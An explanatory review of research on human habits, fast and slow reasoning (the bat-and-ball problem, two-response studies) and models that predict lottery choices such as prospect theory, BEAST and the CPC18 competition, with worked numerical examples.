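If devaluing a reward is so hard to do cleanly, researchers can leave its value alone and change whether the action produces it. This is the contingency degradation test. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used it in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. They measured the link between pressing and reward as a difference between two probabilities:

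ΔP = P(reward if the person presses) − P(reward if she does not)

During training, a press earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP, the chance of coins with a press minus the chance without one, was 0.6. In the test, a press still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time, so ΔP was −0.3 and students did best by not pressing. Over three days, each student saw one symbol in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in 6. If repetition creates habits, students should have found it harder to stop pressing for the symbol they had seen more often.

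None of the three experiments gave evidence of an effect of training. In the first, students responded in about 90% of the available one-second slots at the end of training and in fewer than 40% during the test, with almost no difference between the two symbols. Some students did keep pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing brought the coins, so their behaviour was goal-directed even though the belief was false.

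Molinero and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients pressed more than other people after the link between pressing and reward had weakened. The researchers took this as a sign of habit. But the patients pressed more mainly when pressing still raised the chance of reward slightly (a low but positive ΔP). If pressing has no downside and improves the odds even slightly, it makes sense to press as often as possible. The patients' behaviour looked habitual only because the researchers had expected sensible people to press less as the link weakened.

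### A phone game that did produce habits

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, suspected that the laboratory setting made habits hard to induce. Habits depend on familiar surroundings and build up over weeks, while laboratory participants sit through a few dense sessions with nothing else to do. So they gave 133 people a game to play on their own phones whenever they liked. Each time players opened it, they landed a spaceship, tapped the screen twice and dug for gold worth real money. Opening the game cost one unit of gold, and players found fifteen units about one time in three.

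The gold went into a warehouse. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, players got a message that the warehouse was full, so any more gold they collected that day would be worthless. A player who was thinking about the gold should have stopped at once, because each further visit had a cost and no possible reward.

Players who had trained for longer made more of their usual visits after the gold became worthless. In the fitted statistical model, visits fell from the day before by about 88% in the short-training group and by about 77% and 72% in the two long-training groups. This is the clearest recent evidence that practice can make people less sensitive to an outcome's value. The effect was small, since most visits stopped even after ten days of training.

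The result is weaker for individual players. A score for how far each player adjusted averaged nearly the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45), and the share of players who stopped completely did not differ significantly either. The people who played most were the most likely to stop when the warehouse filled, although they had the most practice and should have had the strongest habits. Gera and colleagues suggest that keen players were also more motivated to track what the gold was worth. Some visits may also have been deliberate, as in the snack experiments. The rules required at least five visits a day, and the researchers suspect that some players paid for extra ones to be sure of staying in the game.

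### Habits that appear within half a second

Another way to look for habits is to give people too little time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues did this with a forced-response task, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues and Molinero and colleagues both describe. Participants learned which of four responses went with each of four cues, in one session or over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct responses for two of the cues and controlled how long participants had to prepare a response after seeing a cue.

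People who had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare often gave the old response, and did so more often after four days of training than after one. This difference disappeared when they had longer to prepare. The participants knew the new rule and could follow it, but the old response was ready sooner. Other experiments have found similar effects. Luque and colleagues found that after three days of training, people were slower to choose correctly when an outcome had lost its value if they had to answer within half a second, but not if they had four seconds. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people switching between two sets of learned behaviours favoured the one they had practised more when they answered within about a second, and this bias had largely gone after two and a half to three seconds.

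These results may explain the repeated failures. People in the snack experiments and the contingency experiments could press at their own pace, so they had time to suppress any habit they had formed. They also only had to refrain from pressing, and work by Du and Haith suggests that deciding whether to respond becomes habitual less easily than choosing which response to make. A negative result in a slow test therefore shows that habit didn't control what people did, but training may still have created a habit.

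Gera and colleagues regard fast errors as only a proxy for the original test, because the classic definition of a habit concerns an outcome that has lost its value. They also cite evidence that slips under time pressure may have another cause. Still, errors in the forced-response tests increase with practice, an effect the snack task lacks. For prediction, a well-practised response is a good guess when someone has half a second to act, but a much poorer one when they have three seconds and a reason to do something else.

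### Two kinds of learner in the two-step task

Computational researchers have studied the same distinction by modelling how people learn from rewards. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action and raises it when a reward follows, without representing how the action led to the reward. A model-based learner has a map of which actions lead where, and works out the best action from the map and the current value of each destination. Many researchers have treated model-free learning as the mathematical form of habit and model-based learning as that of goal-directed action.

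The usual way to tell them apart is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) explains the task. A participant first chooses left or right. In a typical version, left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On the coloured screen she makes another choice, which may or may not earn a reward. The chances of a reward on each screen drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

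The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose she chooses left, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. Let every option start with a value of 0.5, and let a reward of 1 move a value one-fifth of the way towards it, to 0.6. A model-free learner credits the action she took, so left is now worth 0.6 and right still 0.5, and she will probably choose left again. A model-based learner credits the blue screen, and then calculates:

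value of left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

She will probably switch to right, because it is the better way to reach blue. The two learners make different choices only after rare transitions.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
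| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Healthy adults usually show a mix of the two patterns. Many researchers take this as evidence that a habitual system and a planning system both influence each choice.

Feher da Silva and Hare came to doubt this reading after one of their own experiments. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that their participants sometimes responded to rewards in a way that neither kind of learning could explain, which led them to conclude that people had misunderstood the task. To reduce confusion, they rewrote the instructions as a story in which each transition had a physical cause. The new instructions also removed all the evidence of model-free learning.

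Feher da Silva and Hare's *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) argues that a person who plans with a wrong model of the task can look partly model-free. Suppose a participant treats every transition as evidence about the rules. She chooses left, lands on blue, and concludes that left now leads to blue. If she wins there, she chooses left again to get back to blue, and if she loses, she switches to avoid it. Her choices match the model-free column of the table exactly, even though she is planning on every trial. Feher da Silva and Hare found that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways, and in an earlier version of the paper they called the simple division into model-free and model-based learning inadequate to explain behaviour in it.

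Researchers can also mistake model-free learning for planning. In their 2018 simulations, Feher da Silva and Hare fixed the chance of a reward at 80% on one screen and 20% on the other. Purely model-free programs then produced the pattern researchers take as a sign of planning, because the action that usually led to the better screen was also the one the programs had learned to repeat.

Better instructions may not eliminate model-free choices. When another group gave 59 students the same story-based instructions, the students still showed a mixture of model-free and model-based choices, even after the researchers excluded the few who had misunderstood. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) studied people who began a variant of the task with no explanation of its structure. Their early choices were model-free, and only a minority became model-based through experience, but explaining the task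 strongly increased planning. So people may repeat whatever was just rewarded when they don't know how a task works, and plan when someone explains it to them.

Test results are also harder to interpret if people plan several actions at once. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) discusses the proposal that people sometimes choose a whole sequence, such as "left, then left again", and carry it out without attending to the screen in between. If the sequence is rewarded, they choose it again even after a rare transition, which looks model-free although they planned the sequence as a whole. Similarly, a driver may decide once to go to work and then not decide at each turning. Morris and Cushman changed the rewards from win-or-nothing to amounts between −5 and 5, so that choosing whole sequences could no longer produce the same pattern as model-free learning. They found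 signs of both model-free learning and the use of sequences.

Model-free scores have not matched the results of the devaluation test well. Gera and colleagues gave the two-step task to the players of their phone game. In an exploratory analysis, players with higher model-free scores were more likely to stop digging when the gold became worthless. If model-free learning were habit, they should have been less likely to stop. A high model-free score is therefore poor evidence that someone acts from habit.

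### Reflex, false belief or overlooked goal

An agent model can explain in three ways why a person keeps working for something she no longer seems to want. Her planner may be running an old habit, her beliefs may be wrong, or her reward function may include something the observer left out, such as the value of a snack for the journey home. The experimenters still disagree about which explanation is right, even though they chose the reward, tried to remove its value and questioned the participants. Someone who has only a record of choices has much less evidence for deciding among these explanations.

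When someone makes an unhurried choice with something at stake, the experiments support looking for a false belief or a goal the observer has missed before assuming habit. Habit is a more plausible explanation when the person had less than a second to respond, or when the usual response has only just become the wrong one. Telling the person what has changed and giving them time to think can help separate these explanations. Suppose a commuter takes the 7:42 train for its quiet carriage, and keeps taking it after the carriage moves to the 7:55. If she changes trains once someone tells her, she had a false belief. If she knows about the move, walks to the 7:42 anyway and turns back at the door, habit is the likely explanation. If she knows, has time to think and still boards the 7:42 every morning, she may have had another reason for taking it all along.

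That last inference is less secure outside the laboratory. The cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn had plenty of time to stop, and their habits were probably far older than three days. No laboratory study has trained people for years, and participants who know that they are being watched and that money depends on their answers may guard against slips they would let pass at home. The tests also detect a habit only when it conflicts with a goal. Most everyday habits do not, so people could start most of their actions from habit, as they report when prompted during the day, and still override nearly all of those habits when a conflict arises.

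## Quick answers and considered answers

In the forced-response experiments, people with half a second to act often gave a well-practised but wrong response, but they gave the right one when they had longer. Dual-process theories make a similar claim about reasoning, where a quick answer may take a few seconds and a considered one half a minute. If the claim is right, a forecaster who knows how much time and attention a person has should be able to predict which answer that person will give. Psychologists have tested this claim most thoroughly with one short arithmetic problem.

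### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10. The psychologist Shane Frederick published the problem in 2005. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved it.

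Nearly everyone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong makes the same mistake. In *Slower is not always better*, 259 people gave the tempting wrong answer, "10 cents", and only 15 gave any other wrong answer. Because the mistake is systematic, an analyst who fitted the softmax rule to these answers would infer that most people prefer saying "10 cents" to giving the correct answer.

Kahneman and Frederick explained the mistake with a dual-process theory, as did Evans and Stanovich. According to the theory, people split $1.10 into a dollar and ten cents and overlook the words "more than", so 10 cents is their default answer, and most never correct it because checking takes effort. Psychologists call this the default-interventionist account, and it implies that people who answer 5 cents usually thought of 10 cents first. *Slower is not always better* found that right answers took longer than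 "10 cents", which fits the account, but response times don't show what people thought of first.

### Asking the same question twice

In the two-response method, people first answer a problem under time pressure while holding something in memory, which should leave little capacity for deliberation. Then they see the problem again and can think for as long as they like. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) used this method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem.

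*From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical procedure. Participants saw four crosses in a three-by-three grid and had to remember the pattern. They then had eight seconds to read a problem and type an answer, although people without a deadline usually need more than 30 seconds. The problems had new content, such as an office with 150 pens and pencils in total and 100 more pens than pencils. There are 25 pencils, but most people say 50. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the original problem and its answer.

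In each study, one group would later receive an explanation of the problem and the other would not. The table shows how both groups did before any explanation. The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two percentages.

| Group in Boissin and colleagues | Right both times | Wrong, then right | Final right answers that were right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no explanation later | 10.1% | 7.9% | 56% |
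| Study 1, explanation later | 11.9% | 3.2% | 79% |
| Study 2, no explanation later | 5.0% | 1.4% | 78% |
| Study 2, explanation later | 6.2% | 6.8% | 48% |

In three of the four groups, most of the final right answers had already been given within eight seconds. The shares vary a lot because right answers were rare, at no more than 18% in any group. Still, the default-interventionist account implies that the last column should be close to zero.

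The account does better on a person's first encounter with the problem. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves*, gave 62 people 50 versions each. Fourteen reached the right answer on the first version, but only 5 of them had it immediately. The other 9 corrected themselves, and after one or two corrections they gave the right answer immediately on later problems. Another 10 people began with wrong answers, worked out the solution within the first 20 problems, and soon gave it immediately too. Studies that average over several problems therefore count some people as having good intuitions when they learned the solution during the study. Some may also have remembered it, since 17 of the 62 said they had seen the original problem before and could solve it, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

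The remaining 38 people, or 61%, were wrong from start to finish, even though they had no time limit on their second answers. In 59 studies with 72,310 participants, Meyer and Frederick (2023, *The formation and revision of intuitions*) also found that people often kept the wrong answer even when the researchers did what they could to make them reflect. Many kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The default-interventionist account explains why people who don't check get the sum wrong, but these people had every chance to check.

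### The objection that the features do not go together

One type of thinking is usually described as unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and the other as the opposite on all four counts. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object in *The Mythical Number Two* that there is no evidence that these features occur together. No one has shown, for example, that an unconscious process is more likely to be unintentional than intentional.

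*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts their example, the bat-and-ball problem. The answer "10 cents" is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think of, say, 13 cents first. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. So the best-known example of Type 1 thinking has a feature from each list.

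Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson replied that current theories need only one defining feature, such as whether a process runs autonomously, and that the other features need not accompany it. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature unrelated to speed, effort, awareness or error predicts nothing. They also quoted passages in which four of the five describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding and Type 2 processes as slow and effortful.

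Melnikoff and Bargh overstate the point about prediction. If Type 2 processes require working memory by definition, then giving people something to memorise should disrupt those processes, and researchers can test that. But a forecaster can't tell from the definition which answers will change. She also needs to know which answers people can reach only with working memory, and the two-response studies suggest that 5 cents is not one of them.

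### When people start to deliberate

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) builds a new model on the premise that fast and slow thinking can produce the same answer. It begins with a problem in older theories, which hold that people start to deliberate when their quick answer conflicts with the considered one. To notice the conflict, a person would already have to know the considered answer, and so would already have deliberated.

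His solution is that both answers can come to mind quickly, with different strengths. A person starts to deliberate when the two are close in strength. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths, each between 0 and 1, her uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

She deliberates when her uncertainty, U, rises above a threshold, say 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" 0.2, U is 0.4 and she says "10 cents" without further thought. If more practice with such sums has raised "5 cents" to 0.6, U is 0.8 and she stops to think. With still more practice, "5 cents" might reach 0.9 and "10 cents" fall to 0.3. U is then 0.4 again, so she answers "5 cents", correctly, without stopping to think.

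Deliberation changes the strengths and ends when U drops below the threshold. It may not favour the right answer, because people can also use the time to look for reasons to keep the answer they already like. This would explain the stubborn participants in Meyer and Frederick's studies.

Several findings fit the model. People who give the tempting wrong answer tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a version without the trap, even under time pressure. In *Second-guess*, Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) let people guess again after answering "10 cents", and most chose a lower amount, so they seem to have had some sense of what was wrong. In their second study, Boissin and colleagues trained people by explaining the solution after each of three problems. The share of correct first answers rose by 46 percentage points, compared with 6 points for people who got no explanation,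 and the improvement lasted at least two months.

But nobody has measured the strengths independently of the answers they are supposed to explain, so a researcher can account for any pattern of answers afterwards by choosing the right strengths and threshold. Sherman and Klein (2023) raise similar doubts about whether the framework is falsifiable, and De Neys himself presents it as a first sketch.

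Another problem with the formula is that it gives two very weak intuitions the same uncertainty as two very strong ones, so De Neys suggests multiplying U by both strengths. But when a problem is entirely unfamiliar and brings no answer to mind, both strengths are zero, and the revised formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The person would then never start to think, although De Neys holds that this is exactly when she must.

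### Two processes from one preference for brevity

De Neys describes how people might switch between quick and slow thinking. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) addresses why anyone would have both. It proposes that an agent copes better with new tasks if it keeps a short description of what has worked before.

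Their simulated agent has two policies. The default policy is a simple summary of past behaviour, and the control policy determines what the agent actually does. Training maximises:

expected reward − λ × [L(default) + L(control given default)]

L is description length in bits. L(default) measures how complicated the default policy is, and L(control given default) measures how far actual behaviour departs from it. The number λ sets how much brevity matters compared with reward.

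Suppose a commuter's default policy gives her usual train a probability of 90% and the coach 10%. Taking the train for certain adds log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, while taking the coach for certain adds log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. She will therefore take the coach only if it is worth at least 3.2 × λ more to her than the train. She takes it during a train strike, but not to save two minutes.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained such agents on tasks from three areas of psychology. In one task, an agent had to walk to whichever of two places a signal indicated, and the signal indicated one place more often than the other. The default policy came to ignore the signal. When the researchers removed the control policy, the agent always walked to the more common place, much as some patients with damage to the front of the brain go to familiar destinations. In another task, agents named the colour in which a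 word was printed, and they were slower when the word was the name of a different colour, as people are. Agents also learned to choose by a single feature of the options and ignore the rest, but they compared the options more fully when the penalty for departing from the default was smaller.

One principle produces all these patterns, which counts in its favour, but the match is only qualitative. On the two-step task, the default policy looked model-free and the control policy looked model-based only under carefully chosen settings. Other settings gave mixtures. The agents also adjusted more slowly after long training when an action stopped affecting the reward, but students in the contingency experiments, which tested much the same thing, showed no such effect of training. The researchers did not simulate the bat-and-ball problem, so their account of heuristics has not been tested on the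 case psychologists know best.

### What the theory predicts in advance

A forecaster needs to know beforehand which mistake people will make, who will make it and how much being busy or hurried matters. Dual-process theory is most useful for predicting which mistake, at least on problems with a known trap. Boissin and colleagues included control problems without the words "more than", such as an office with 150 pens and pencils of which 100 are pens. Under the same deadline and memory load, about 94% of first answers to these were right, compared with 5–12% for the versions with the trap before training. But researchers designed the trap, and the theory gives no general method for finding traps in problems that nobody has studied. A forecaster would also learn more from how errors are distributed than from how fast or controlled a process is, but *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring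 the Source and Nature of Noise* points out that dual-process researchers have mainly classified processes by speed and control, and have paid less attention to the distribution of errors.

*The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive ability correlates 0.44 with right first answers and only 0.22 with later corrections, whereas the older account implies that ability should mainly help people correct themselves. Even the larger correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between people unexplained. A person's earlier answers are a better guide than ability. After the first 20 problems in Raoelison and De Neys's study, predicting that each person would repeat their last answer would have been right most of the time.

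Time pressure and mental load reduce accuracy less than the theory's popularity suggests. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which they lowered accuracy on a wide range of classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. So most people who could solve a problem without these constraints could also solve it with them.

Cooperation is a harder test because there is no right answer. In the usual experiment, anonymous strangers who will never meet again decide how much money to keep and how much to share. Rand, Greene and Nowak argued in 2012 that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they think, so time pressure should make them share more. Other researchers argued that people are selfish on impulse and need self-control to share. Both groups used dual-process theory, so the theory alone did not settle even the direction of the effect.

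Early experiments suggested that deciding quickly makes people more generous. De Neys lists the large replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) among the later studies that failed to confirm such effects. He also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Rand, in which limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. That figure may be too high if some of the experiments excluded people who missed the deadline for deciding. If generous people decide faster, excluding the slow ones leaves a more generous group even when the deadline did not change anyone's choice.

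If the effect is real and 50 people in 100 would share when they had plenty of time, a forecaster who learns that they are in a hurry should expect about 52 or 53 to share. The forecaster has learned almost nothing about any one of them. Two-response studies also suggest that hurry matters little, since people who choose selfishly after reflection have usually made the same choice at once. De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

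### One agent or two

There is only weak evidence that quick and slow thinking pursue different goals or reliably give different answers, either of which would be a reason to represent a person as two agents. Someone who answers "10 cents" presumably wants to be right as much as someone who thinks for a minute, and quick and slow thinking often give the same answer. Even in the simulated agent of Moskovitz and colleagues, which has two policies, both are trained to maximise the same quantity.

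One agent with variable effort is a better model, but raising β in the softmax rule isn't enough to represent effort, because many people think longer about the bat-and-ball problem without becoming more accurate. The planner also has to specify which answers come to mind, how strongly, and what would lead the person to doubt them. Models of choice that include a penalty for thinking supply only part of this.

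A forecaster who only wants to predict people's answers needs neither model. The share of people who fell for the same problem before, together with the person's own earlier answers, is usually enough. The agent model becomes useful when someone wants to change the answer or find out why people gave it. In the studies by Boissin and colleagues, unlimited time to think raised accuracy before training by 1 to 7 percentage points, while a short explanation raised the accuracy of final answers by 34 points in one study and 47 in the other. So an assistant that doubts whether a user's hasty choice reflects what she wants will often learn more by telling her what she may have overlooked than by asking her to take her time.

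## Predicting choices between lotteries and in simple games

A choice between a safe amount of money and a risky one depends partly on what the person wants, so it has no right answer or known trap, unlike the bat-and-ball problem. Economists and psychologists have built theories to predict such choices and tested them mostly on lotteries, which are lists of amounts of money with their probabilities. The task is artificial, but the experimenter knows exactly what information each participant has and can create a new problem by changing the numbers. Researchers can therefore measure both how well a theory predicts and how much better any theory could do.

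### One choice, three theories

Suppose someone can choose between 9 shekels for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of paying 100 shekels and otherwise nothing. The simplest theory is that people maximise expected value, the average payoff over many plays. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10 shekels, so the theory predicts that this person will gamble.

Expected utility theory allows each additional shekel to matter less than the one before. It replaces an amount x with its utility, often x^α, where α (alpha) is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. If α is 0.91, then 9 shekels have a utility of 7.39 and 100 shekels a utility of 66.07. A 10% chance of 100 shekels has an expected utility of 0.1 × 66.07 = 6.61, so a person with this α should take the 9 shekels.

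Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory, makes two further changes. It counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and it replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The numbers γ (gamma) and δ (delta) control how much the weights differ from the true probabilities. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) fitted a version of the theory to 182 problems and got α = 0.91, γ = 0.84 and δ = 0.83. With these values, a 10% chance has a weight of 11.6%, and the gamble is worth 7.66.

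| Theory | 9 shekels for certain | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9 | 10 | gamble |
| Expected utility | 7.39 | 6.61 | certain amount |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 7.39 | 7.66 | gamble, narrowly |

Plonsky and colleagues' fitted version also includes the softmax rule, with a β of 0.25. For a difference as small as 0.27, the rule predicts that 52% of people will gamble.

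The prediction depends on these fitted numbers as much as on the theory. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers of students in Zurich, and their values give a 10% chance a weight of 13.6%. By their formula, the gamble is worth about as much as getting 15 for certain, which makes it clearly the better choice.

### Imagining a few outcomes

Psychologists went on to discover many more departures from expected utility, and *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) notes how hard it has become to capture them all in one model. One of the most successful attempts is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. It has no curved utilities and no decision weights. Instead, it assumes that people have a rough sense of each option's expected value and also imagine a few ways that things could turn out. They choose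 option A over option B if:

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + noise > 0

EV is expected value, and ST is the average of the outcomes the person imagines, usually no more than three. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) describes four "sampling tools" that can supply each imagined outcome. The unbiased tool draws an outcome with its true probability. The uniform tool treats all outcomes as equally likely, the pessimistic tool picks the worst one, and the sign tool registers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.

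Suppose the woman with the 9 shekels imagines three rounds, all with the unbiased tool. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the 100 shekels never come up. The gamble then averages zero, 9 less than the certain amount. Its 1-shekel advantage in expected value is too small to offset this, so she takes the 9 shekels unless the noise is large. If the 100 comes up at least once, the gamble averages at least 33 and she will almost certainly take it. If she uses the uniform tool for one of the three rounds, the chance of missing the 100 falls to about 40%, and she will probably gamble. To predict how a population will split, a researcher simulates many such people and averages their choices. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) simulates 1,500 people for each problem.

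BEAST's simulated people imagine the outcomes of both options together and use the same tool for both, so the appeal of one option depends on the other. Agassi and Plonsky interpret this as anticipated regret. The gambler would wish she had taken the 9 shekels nine times in ten, and someone who imagines only a few outcomes is likely to notice this and overlook the rare big win. In prospect theory, by contrast, a person values each lottery separately, and every outcome contributes to its value.

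Agassi and Plonsky attribute the biased tools to learning. People treat a new problem like past situations that seem similar, and use whatever worked in them. Pessimism makes sense if an opponent can influence the outcome, and ignoring the stated probabilities makes sense if they are often false. BEAST doesn't model how people judge similarity. It is built on the assumption that people use the three biased tools equally often.

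### Thinking as a cost

Three imagined outcomes may seem too few, but imagining more takes effort. Resource rationality, an approach associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, counts this effort as part of what a person optimises. Bounded rationality leaves open which shortcuts people take. Resource rationality adds the assumption that they take the best ones available to them, meaning those that maximise:

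expected value of the resulting choice − expected cost of thinking

Suppose one of two options is worth 10 shekels more than the other and comes out ahead in 70% of imagined rounds. A person who imagines some rounds and picks the option that wins most of them will choose the better one 70% of the time with one round, 78.4% with three and 83.7% with five. Suppose also that the effort of imagining each round is worth 0.3 shekels to her. Going from one round to three takes effort worth 0.6 shekels and raises her expected gain by 0.84. Going from three to five takes the same effort but adds only 0.53, so she should stop at three. If the difference between the options were 100 shekels, she should keep going past three.

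This approach is attractive because it derives mistakes from a person's goals and limits, and so predicts when she will be more careful. But an observer can't see how much effort thinking takes her, and could make almost any mistake look optimal by assuming a suitable amount. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so people would have to learn from experience when to stop. And effort alone does not easily explain errors that people make even with plenty of time, as some did when they still answered "10 cents" with no time limit.

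### A competition with sixty unseen problems

Erev, Plonsky and three others organised a competition, CPC18, to predict choices that nobody outside their team had seen, because researchers can easily fit a theory to choices they have already seen. It used 270 problems and 694,500 decisions by 926 people, most of them students at two Israeli universities. The problems came from a range wide enough to reproduce 14 well-known anomalies of choice, and in some, one option's probabilities were hidden. Each participant faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. From the sixth choice on, they saw what both options had paid after each choice.

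Teams could train their models on 210 of the problems. For the other 60, they predicted the share of choices going to one of the options in each block of five rounds, which made 300 predictions. They submitted their programs before the organisers released these 60 problems. Of the 46 teams that registered, 20 submitted an entry in time.

The organisers expressed each result as an equivalent number of observations. Suppose a forecaster has no theory and simply asks n people what they would choose, then uses their average to predict the next person. The more people she asks, the better her average. A model's equivalent number of observations is the n at which her average becomes as accurate as the model. If V is the variance between people's choices and d is the distance between the model's prediction and the true population average, then:

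equivalent number of observations = V ÷ d²

The average choice of n people estimates the true share with an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the variance of individual choices. If 70% of people would gamble, V is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a model that misses the true share by nine percentage points is as accurate as averaging the choices of 0.21/0.09², or about 26, people.

The winning entry was worth 23.7 people, and its predictions were typically off by about 7.5 percentage points. It used the same inputs as a baseline model that the organisers had published, but replaced that model's machine-learning method with gradient boosting. The inputs included BEAST's predictions and features of each problem based on BEAST. The runner-up, a modified BEAST with no machine learning, was worth 22.7 people, a difference well within the range of chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory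 came 16th. It was worth 15.2 people and did significantly worse than the winner.

So theory helped, but a forecaster who could ask 25 people about each new problem would have beaten every entry. The ranking near the top means little, since 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on ordinary lotteries, using only the choices people made before any feedback. They tested each theory alone and as an input to a machine-learning program. Under the priority heuristic in the table, people compare the worst outcomes first and look at other features only if the worst outcomes are similar.

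| Theory | People it is worth alone | People it is worth with machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with softmax | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

Without noise, prospect theory predicts that everyone will choose the better option, however small the difference. A forecaster would do slightly better by asking one person instead. Although the softmax rule has faults, adding noise with it makes the theory more than seven times as useful.

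The comparison may favour BEAST. Some of the organisers had developed it using a similar range of problems in an earlier competition, and they fitted it to more data than the other theories. However, it was not designed mainly for choices without feedback. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that it predicts well because it is based on research into how people and animals learn. Classical theories assume that people understand and believe the stated probabilities, yet feedback changes people's choices even when it gives them no new information.

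### What more data adds

A program with no theory might simply have needed more than 210 problems to learn from. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested this with two larger datasets in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. The winning method, which they named BEAST-GB, predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data, so theory remained useful when data were plentiful. BEAST-GB also predicted choices well in experiments unlike those in its training data. One approach in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses language models to extract features based on BEAST from lotteries described in words.

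Large datasets can also improve the theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They trained an unrestricted neural network and also networks that had to obey the assumptions of a particular theory. Such a restricted network finds the best version of its theory, so if it still predicts worse than the unrestricted one, the theory's assumptions are at fault.

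Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths recount in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that a modified prospect theory, in which loss aversion and probability weighting vary with the problem, eventually matched the unrestricted network. This variation improves prediction but makes it harder to treat loss aversion as a fixed part of what a person wants, since the same person may show strong loss aversion in one choice and little in the next.

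Researchers may not always be able to turn a good predictor into a readable theory. Reichman and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts an option if it has at least a set number of certain features. A buyer might want a car with at least two of three features: an electric motor, white paint and a low price. No efficient general method is known for finding a rule of this form that fits a set of choices. A program that can give the features any weights can find an accurate predictor quickly, but the weights may not show which features matter to the buyer.

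### How complete the theories are

Fudenberg and colleagues' measure of completeness shows how much of the achievable improvement a model has made, which the equivalent number of observations does not. They applied it to 8,906 valuations by 179 Zurich students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive baseline was the lottery's expected value, and the researchers estimated the lowest achievable error by predicting the average answer to each lottery.

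| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory predicts nearly as well as any theory could from the amounts and probabilities alone, yet it removes only 35% of the baseline error. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between students who looked at the same lottery. A better theory of lotteries would barely reduce this error, but knowing more about each student might. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their response times or by their answers to other lotteries.

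Prospect theory may have reached 95% but done poorly against BEAST because the tasks differed. The Zurich students valued two-outcome lotteries one at a time, while CPC18 participants chose between options that could have up to ten outcomes. Prospect theory also has four adjustable numbers, and Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be flexible enough to fit many patterns on a set of lotteries as simple as the Zurich one.

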